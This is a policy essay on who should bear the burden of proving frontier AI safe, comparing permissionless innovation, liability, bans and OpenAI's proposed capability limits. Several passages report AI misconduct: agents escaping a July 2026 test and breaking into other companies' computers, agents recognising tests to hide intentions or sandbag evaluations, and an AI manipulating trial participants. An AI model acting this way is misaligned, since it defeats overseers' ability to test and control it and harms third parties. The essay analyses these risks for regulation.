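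Proportion works best for harms that happen often enough to be counted. Advocates of affirmative safety are mainly worried about events that have never happened, so a calculation of expected harm can give almost any answer. In the example of the £20 million safeguard, the expected benefit was £10 million a year. If the true probability of catastrophe is a tenth of the estimate, the benefit is £1 million and even the British test might not require the safeguard. If it is ten times the estimate, the benefit is £100 million and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require it.

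The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. They argue that governments should not commit to policies based on such estimates. Advocates of affirmative safety agree that the estimates are poor, but they think that if nobody can say whether a system is safe, its developer should find out before going ahead.

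Regulators who support proportionate rules do not always agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. HSE writes in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that British safety regulation often gives more weight to the severity of a possible harm than to its probability, particularly where the danger is very uncertain, as with the release of genetically modified organisms. On that reasoning, a supporter of proportionate rules could accept a heavy burden of proof for a few AI systems without trusting anyone's estimate of how likely they are to cause harm.

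The British approach also limits such worries, because HSE expects companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. Without such a limit, anyone could demand proof of safety for any product by imagining a large enough disaster. Help with biological weapons would probably count as foreseeable, given what AI companies have reported, and so would agents escaping from a test, after the events of July 2026. People disagree much more about whether a system could go on to take permanent control from humans.

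Advocates also need some way to rank risks, because a regulator has to choose which systems to cover before developers submit any evidence about them. Laws often use training compute for this, although it is a crude guide to danger. Casper and colleagues defend its use in process rules, where the worst likely result of a mistake is unnecessary paperwork for a company. For rules that stop a company deploying a model, they say governments would need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can be updated over time.

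## The case for permissionless innovation

Casper and colleagues want careful cost-benefit analysis before a government stops a company from deploying a model. Supporters of permissionless innovation doubt that anyone can do this analysis well until people have used the technology. They would allow new technology by default and deal with harms as they appear.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, has argued for permissionless innovation for many years. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, he describes a choice between the precautionary principle, under which the law presumes a new algorithm is harmful until it is proven safe, and permissionless innovation, under which the law generally allows it by default.

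Blackstone favored protecting the accused because he thought punishing an innocent person was much worse than letting a guilty one go free. The comparison with criminal trials therefore supports Thierer only if holding back a safe AI system is much worse than releasing a dangerous one, which advocates of affirmative safety dispute.

Thierer allows exceptions. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft for the Technology Liberation Front, he accepts that many hybrid approaches exist, though he thinks the initial legal default is the crucial choice. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his view as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". In his 2025 testimony to Congress, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he wanted federal standards bodies to oversee the safety of frontier models,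 with more money and authority. But he would probably let a developer proceed with a model it can't show is safe, because the lack of proof would probably not count as a concrete threat.

### Learning from mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed this view's main theory of safety. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* defending his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". In the letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), he argued that accidents show that risk is part of life.

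Some of Aaron Wildavsky's opponents wanted to keep a technology off the market until its developers had solved the problems it would create. Wildavsky thought this demanded trials without errors, although people find many problems only by using a technology. His later book, *Searching for Safety*, compares anticipation, which tries to prevent harm in advance, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually better because small errors teach people how to avoid large ones.

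With the Comet, the first jet airliner, experience revealed a danger that the approval process had missed, and the loss of life was terrible but limited. Its makers had tested the cabin under pressure and the authorities had certified it, but two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators then pumped water in and out of a complete cabin until it cracked, and traced the crashes to metal fatigue. Later designers used these findings.

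Caution can also make people less safe. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead companies to replace it with one they knew much less about. Similarly, a regulator that held back a new AI model might leave people using an older one with weaker safeguards. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* also describes his argument that wealth protects health, since richer people can afford better food, safer homes and more doctors. An expensive rule could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented.

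Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His theory, like Gans's argument for faster adoption, is therefore strongest for AI products whose failures would be small and easy to notice.

### What delay costs

Critics think approval requirements make regulators too cautious. People hurt by a dangerous product often know what hurt them, and an official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain it to Congress. But people who would have benefited from a delayed product rarely know they lost anything, so officials hear few complaints about a drug that arrives two years late.

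Economists have measured the losses caused by delays in approving medicines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years to patients and companies. They based their estimate of the harm from faster approval on drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and put its extreme upper limit at about 56,000 life-years.

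Faster review therefore did much more good than harm, even on cautious assumptions. But drug companies still had to show that their products were safe and effective, and the FDA reviewed the evidence sooner. The study is strong evidence for giving an AI regulator enough staff, but only weak evidence against requiring approval.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) found that a single standard for approving drugs is too cautious for some diseases and too lax for others. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial. They weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, the best figure was about 24 to 28 per cent, roughly ten times as lenient. For prostate cancer it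 was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, stricter than usual.

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017) compared approval times for the first high-risk medical device of a given type with those for later devices of the same type. The first took 34 per cent longer, or about 7.2 months, which added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, and approval was faster once the FDA had published clear guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to go first, perhaps because they can least afford the wait, though the study can't rule out other reasons.

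These results apply only partly to frontier AI. A patient with no treatment may die during a delay, while someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one. A drug's harms fall mostly on the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model. However, a general-purpose model goes into many other products, so delaying it could delay all of them. Stern's finding on guidelines applies best, and it poses a problem for affirmative safety because regulators do not yet know how to write clear guidelines for the most capable models.

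### The price of asking permission

Many opponents, like the start-up group Engine, worry that requiring approval would protect large companies from competition. Thierer quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", because people with resources will get through it and others will not. A £20 million safety case, as in the earlier example, would add 1 per cent to the budget of a company spending £2 billion on a model and 40 per cent to that of a start-up spending £50 million.

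Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Advocates can answer most of this concern by exempting small models. Start-ups that wanted to compete at the frontier would still face the burden, although computing costs already keep nearly all of them out.

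### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, also object to approving models before release. They argue that no one can list every harm a general-purpose model might cause, and that its developer can't see how people will use each answer. For example, a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a dangerous link, may have the same text as an honest marketing email, so the model that writes it can't distinguish the two. An email filter is better placed to stop the harm because it can check the sender and the link.

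In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands. They want governments to collect better evidence on AI's effects, encourage incident reporting and help defenders use AI. They prefer this approach partly because it would be useful even if predictions of catastrophe turned out to be wrong.

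Narayanan and Kapoor think society can handle harms as they arise, for several reasons. They expect AI to spread slowly, because hospitals, banks and factories must change how they work before they can rely on it, and this gives people time to notice problems. AI also gives defenders better tools. For example, a software company can use it to find its own security flaws before an attacker does. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that badly misreads its instructions to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

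Advocates of permissionless innovation also consider restriction fragile, because it works only if every capable developer complies, and this gets harder as models get cheaper to build. A single leak can defeat it, and society may then have no other defence ready. Restriction also puts the technology in a few companies' hands, so a failure at one of them affects more people.

The argument from slow adoption is good for hospitals but weaker for criminals, because an attacker does not have to reorganise an institution. Slow adoption also gave no protection in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted the prototype. The argument from small failures depends on a system behaving the same way in minor tasks as in major ones, which is less certain when models can recognise a test.

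Defences work better when they can be deployed quickly. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Resilience is therefore a better answer to most cyberattacks than to an engineered pandemic. A government can also follow much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including paying for stronger defences, and still require a few developers to prove that their systems are safe.

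### Liability after harm

Supporters of permissionless innovation rely largely on courts, rather than prior approval, to make developers careful. Thierer points out that every state already has general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and that the Massachusetts attorney general's office has said such laws apply to AI.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, has drafted a federal bill based on this idea, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). In it, he says that tort law is better suited to fast-changing AI than fixed regulations or licensing. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in four areas, including discrimination and mental health, for a three-year "learning period". Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish safety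 policies, including criteria for stopping training or release, but they would not have to prove that their models were safe.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than prior regulation when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and when checking every company would be expensive. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might escape a lawsuit because nobody could trace the harm to it. Shavell thought society should generally use both.

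Liability suits most AI products. If a chatbot gives a shop owner bad tax advice, she knows who supplied it, the loss is limited, and the company can compensate her. An agency that approved every such chatbot in advance would spend a great deal to prevent small losses.

The same conditions support the opposite conclusion for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer and insurers could pay at most $20 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but their expected payment is only $20 million, or 500 times less. The developer might also escape a lawsuit if nobody could establish which model had helped carry out an attack, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Checking about 20 frontier models a year would also cost little by comparison.

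Shavell's point about knowledge still favours liability, because developers know more than officials. Affirmative safety partly addresses this problem if developers may choose their own safeguards, as British offshore operators do.

### Losses too large to insure

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has tried to make liability work for catastrophes, first by changing what victims must prove. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether a company took customary precautions, just as they ask whether a driver was speeding or drunk. They seldom ask whether the activity itself, such as the drive, was worth the danger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil therefore proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for harm from their systems' inherent dangers, even if they were careful, as the law does with people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

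Weil's second change deals with losses that no company could pay. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part, some of whom then suffer severe side effects. The harm is limited, but it would show that the system will deceive people.

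Punitive damages can cover a catastrophe only if such near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount that a company and its insurers could pay. In the example above, that amount is $20 billion, so deterring a $10 trillion catastrophe would take 500 near misses per catastrophe. With only ten, the developer would face the equivalent of $200 billion, or 2 per cent of the damage.

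Nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. A system that hid its intentions until it could escape control might produce none. Courts would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts could disagree about that almost as much after a near miss as before the release. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to require FDA-style approval as a backstop.

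Weil argues that strict liability would not slow useful innovation, because companies would still release systems whose benefits exceeded their harms. This is true only if the company earns enough of the benefit. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, including $2 billion for its developer, and cause $4 billion in expected harm. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it.

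Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, also proposes compulsory insurance for developers of potentially hazardous systems. This is close to affirmative safety, with an insurer as the judge, because a developer could not deploy such a system until it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. But the insurer could lose no more than the policy's limit, so it too would have little reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

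### The right to compute

Some American states have made permissionless innovation a legal right. Montana's governor signed the first such law in April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when state or local government restrictions on the lawful use of computing resources infringe rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test to laws that limit fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

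The Act defines restrictions to include tests and permits, so it could apply to a state rule requiring AI developers to prove safety before they proceed. The state would then have to justify the rule before imposing it. The Act's examples of compelling interests include fraud and harmful deepfakes but not catastrophic risk, although the list is not exhaustive. The Act does not limit the federal government.

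| Rule | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges it | The default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | The injured person | More likely than not that a lack of reasonable care caused the harm | A court | The developer pays nothing |
| Weil's strict liability | The injured person | More likely than not that the system's inherent danger caused the harm | A court | The developer pays nothing |
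| Montana's right to compute | The government | Enough to show that the restriction is necessary and narrow | A court | The restriction falls |

The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which favours right-to-compute laws, reports similar bills in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. It quotes a supporter of an Ohio bill, who wrote that "the government must justify restrictions, not the other way around". The Mackinac Center also says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review, but the enacted law contains neither. The law requires a company to write a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure, but only after deploying the system.

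Support in other states has been uneven. New Hampshire's House passed a bill, but its Senate sent it for further study in May 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The House had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the same subject in January. Critics argue, in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* and elsewhere, that the laws would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as companies are building huge data centres.

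### Washington since 2025

President Trump adopted much of this view at the start of his second term. In January 2025 he issued an executive order that prioritized deregulation and AI innovation (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). In December 2025 he ordered a new task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). States still enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier.

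In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But in June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked all users from both. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the administration now runs a "de facto" licensing system under a framework it has not published.

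According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), AI executives who had supported deregulation complained that these interventions were worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Their complaint is evidence that developers may not be free to release a model even when there is no formal approval rule. An alarmed government can still step in, and developers then have less idea of what evidence would satisfy it.

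In September Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which he described as "tremendous self-policing". Baker Botts, a law firm, reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, and that a new task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

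The political situation may soon change, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded by predicting that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models, and that it would withhold approval to suppress "disinformation" and dissenting opinions, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

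Sacks was predicting what a law would contain before Congress had passed it. Still, an official who can block a model could also demand changes to its answers about politics, and a company eager to release it might agree without contesting the demand. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the approval review to risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and by letting developers appeal decisions in court.

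## The case for a ban until safety can be shown

A federal department of the kind Sacks predicted could approve a frontier model only if its developer could show that it was safe. Some AI researchers think that no developer can yet do this for the most capable systems. If they are right, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application for such a system. These researchers would rather ban the systems openly until the science improves.

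Most supporters of a ban worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and about agents that could plan ways to escape human control. They do not want to stop AI altogether, and would still allow translation software and tools for reading medical scans.

### Agents that no test can clear

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made the technical argument in *Science* in April 2024. Their article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, deals with what they call long-term planning agents, which rank possible plans by how much each is predicted to advance their goal over a long period.

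Developers train many agents with rewards. Software scores the agent's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cohen and colleagues consider a very capable agent that plans to collect as much reward as possible far into the future. Because people could withhold the reward, the agent has a reason to take control of it from them if it gets the chance.

Safety tests are unreliable for the same reason. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Testers could give it a real opportunity to escape and see what it does, but that would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests of a sufficiently capable agent will probably be either unsafe or uninformative.

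Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that an agent is dangerous. A safe agent always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the regulator should revise the probability of danger to:

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p*, the probability before testing that an agent is dangerous, is 20 per cent. If a dangerous agent passes the test one time in 20, a pass lowers that probability to about 1.2 per cent. If a dangerous agent passes nine times in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 18 per cent. If a dangerous agent always passes, the probability stays at 20 per cent, however often the testers repeat the test. The 3/*n* rule does not help here, because it assumes that a system fails as often in testing as in use.

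Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Regulators could not rely on tests to identify these agents, so they would control the resources needed to build them, such as computing power and very large trained models.

The argument depends on agents having long-range goals and enough skill to hide them, and nobody is sure that current training methods produce such agents. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's habits during training, and that the finished agent need not want reward. Such an agent would have no particular reason to seize control of its reward. Turner's point weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because the agent might still have picked up some other long-range goal and behave well in tests to pursue it later.

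The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports only part of the claim about testing. The test was dangerous, because the agents broke into other companies' computers before anyone stopped them, but it was also informative, because it exposed their misbehavior. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is better evidence that a regulator may learn little from a clean test result.

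A developer could also offer evidence that does not depend on good behaviour, such as evidence that its agent lacks the skills to escape. This works for weak agents, but an agent that can fake good behaviour could also deliberately do badly on a test of its skills, and researchers cannot yet read a large model's inner workings well enough to rule that out. The argument for a ban is therefore strong for a future agent that plans years ahead and understands its situation, and much weaker for most of the AI that people use today.

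### "This is really a ban"

Some opponents of affirmative safety object that it already amounts to a ban, as one reader of Wasil's 2023 forum post did. Wasil replied that a burden of proof and a ban seemed quite different to him.

The reader argued that a burden of proof makes sense when people know that some kinds of model are safe and want developers to show that they are building those. Without that knowledge, officials must either block everything or accept a substitute for proof. The substitute might be a 6,000-page document that only a company with a compliance department could write, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur, which may have little to do with catastrophe.

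The usual reply is that "proof" here means convincing evidence, as it does in court. This is a good answer to the literal reading, but it does not answer the worry about substitutes, because a regulator that asked only for convincing evidence might still find that nobody had any.

Whether affirmative safety is a ban therefore depends on the system. Weak systems can pass, but the strongest may not. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have come to doubt that releasing their strongest models would be safe, and that some are debating whether to train new ones at all. This is second-hand evidence about opinion inside two companies, but those employees have seen the models and the test results.

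A safety requirement that nobody can meet today may still encourage safety research, but the regulator may weaken it before that research succeeds. A company that has spent $2 billion on a model will press hard for approval, and officials may accept a weak safety case to avoid wasting the investment. An explicit ban avoids this because the company knows not to spend the money in the first place.

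### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The early signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people later signed.

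A regulator's approval is a decision about one applicant. The developer submits its evidence, named officials judge it against a standard, and the developer can usually appeal. Scientific consensus has no such procedure. No particular person has to produce the evidence, and nobody can appeal to a court over a lack of consensus. The Statement also does not specify how many scientists would make a consensus or who would count them.

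Scientific consensus is usually harder to obtain than a regulator's approval. Suppose 80 of 100 qualified scientists think a method for building superintelligence is safe. A regulator who found their evidence convincing could approve it, but if consensus were required, the other 20 might be enough to keep the prohibition in place. Requiring consensus therefore makes it less likely that something dangerous is released and more likely that something safe is held back. It also protects against a regulator that has become too close to the companies, although experts can be wrong together, as financial economists were before 2008.

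Public support is a different kind of condition because it is not evidence of safety. People could accept that a superintelligence would do exactly what its owners wanted and still reject it, perhaps because they did not want to lose their jobs or did not trust the owners. Affirmative safety takes such objections into account only if the regulator counts these harms as risks. Wasil and colleagues go partway by including economic shocks and concentration of power among the risks.

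### The Sanders bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, though its full text was not yet available, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team.

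The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would pause other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy it. The pause would end when the government was ready, regardless of what evidence of safety developers had, but the approval stage could work much like affirmative safety.

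A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal, and the published descriptions differ. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. According to MeriTalk, the bill's summary also covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

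The summary's broader definition might cover models that companies already sell. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If a court took a similar view, the bill would outlaw Astra, even though it is aimed at future systems.

The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. It had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. If it does not pass before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, but with a president who opposes such rules.

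### Limits that rise with safeguards

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Infocom, a Greek technology publication citing TechCrunch, reported that the post came a few hours after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented his own legislative proposals.

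Altman and Brockman want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

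Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Small improvements in prediction came with large changes in ability. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be.

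He proposes that developers agree not to pass a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to the current method of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in the measure:

- Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, and Infocom reports that outsiders cannot verify them.
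- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. A limit of 0.70 would not by itself identify the danger it was meant to prevent.
- It does not register progress outside pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest score possible. As models approach it, smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger leaps in ability, so limits set at equal intervals would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

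Perplexity doesn't register later training, which looks like its most serious flaw as the basis for a binding limit, because a company could stay within the limit while making its models much more dangerous. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, which should help if companies can agree on them. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, since companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

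Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of proposing no limits. That is a fair reading of the text, since a limit with no stated level and nobody to enforce it restrains no one. But Altman and Brockman do want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a company could fail that condition.

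The proposal is a considerable change from what OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Altman and Brockman now write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it. Their 2023 objection also applies to this proposal, because shared limits require someone to notice when a laboratory anywhere in the world exceeds them.

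Enforcing a limit is easier while only a few companies with enormous data centres can reach it, and it will get harder as training becomes cheaper. Affirmative safety is also hard to enforce across borders, since an American regulator cannot refuse permission to a laboratory in another country. OpenAI's experience shows why companies want shared rules. It says that pausing training of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether its rivals were applying comparable standards.

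### A closed class or an open application

Affirmative safety and a ban with an exit condition both make the developer wait while the evidence is missing, but they differ in what can end the wait.

| Proposal | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges it | The default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Broad scientific consensus, plus public support | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | The prohibition stays |
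| Sanders bill, superintelligence | Nobody, since no evidence would lift the ban | Not applicable | Congress, if it changed the law | The ban is permanent |
| Sanders bill, other advanced AI | The developer, under federal review | Set by a new department | The department | A pause, then no deployment without approval |
| Altman and Brockman | The developer | Enough to show "sufficient" safeguards | Not specified | Progress stops at the limit |

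Under affirmative safety, a developer with good evidence that its own system is safe can proceed while its competitors wait, but under the Statement it would have to wait until the prohibition on the whole class of systems ended. This weakens its incentive to pay for safety research, because a discovery that lifted the prohibition would help every competitor equally. Governments could compensate by funding the research themselves.

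A ban on the whole class is also easier to enforce in one respect. Inspectors only have to establish that a company is building a forbidden system, without judging a long technical argument about whether that system is safe. They still need a workable definition of what is forbidden, and the Sanders bill shows that this is hard to write.

Both rules can work as intended only if researchers can learn about dangerous systems by studying weaker ones. A ban on superintelligence would leave them many less capable models to experiment on, and methods that kept those models under control might also work on stronger ones. Cohen and colleagues' argument gives reason to doubt this, because a weak agent may behave well only because it is unable to misbehave. If the lessons do not carry over, scientists would have to build something the ban forbids before they could reach the consensus needed to lift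 it.

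## Which AI systems should carry the burden

A law that makes developers prove safety must define the systems it covers, just as the Sanders bill needs a workable definition of superintelligence. A definition that is too broad would require the maker of a recipe chatbot to write a safety case, while one that is too narrow would let a company release a dangerous model without providing evidence that it is safe.

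### The circularity problem

Wasil and colleagues want to cover a set of systems that includes the models described in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. The order described models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making biological weapons much easier to design. This describes the right systems, but a regulator can't tell whether a model fits the description without evidence about its dangers, which the rule is supposed to produce.

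A government that required every AI developer to provide evidence of safety would burden the makers of thousands of harmless products. Requiring evidence only after the regulator has shown that a model is dangerous would put the burden of proof back on the regulator.

Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. EU lawmakers accepted much the same point in the preamble to the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*.

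The usual solution has two steps. A regulator first picks out a small group of developers, using an easy measurement that doesn't require knowing what a model can do. Each of these developers must then test its model, which counts as dangerous unless the developer can rule that out. The first step can therefore be crude, as long as it picks out every developer whose model might be dangerous.

### Training compute

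Training compute is the most common of the measurements that are easy to take. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

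California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues (2026) report that the law requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Belfield puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the original case for using training compute to decide which systems carry the burden. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are usually more capable, and compute is fairly easy to define and check. The largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice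 a year.

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. If the price of compute halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $12.5 million in six years. The sponsors of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, addressed this by adding a second condition for coverage, that the compute cost at least $100 million.

### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

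Compute thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless (*The Closing Window*, 2026). Changes in how companies build AI have weakened both conditions.

When legislators first chose these thresholds, developers used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute for pretraining. By mid-2025, industry observers thought later training took 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Ball is the former White House adviser whose draft federal bill relies on liability, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They describe how OpenAI used later training to teach its o1 model to reason before answering. A few months later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a much smaller model that matched o1 in mathematics and coding but was probably well below 10^26 FLOP.

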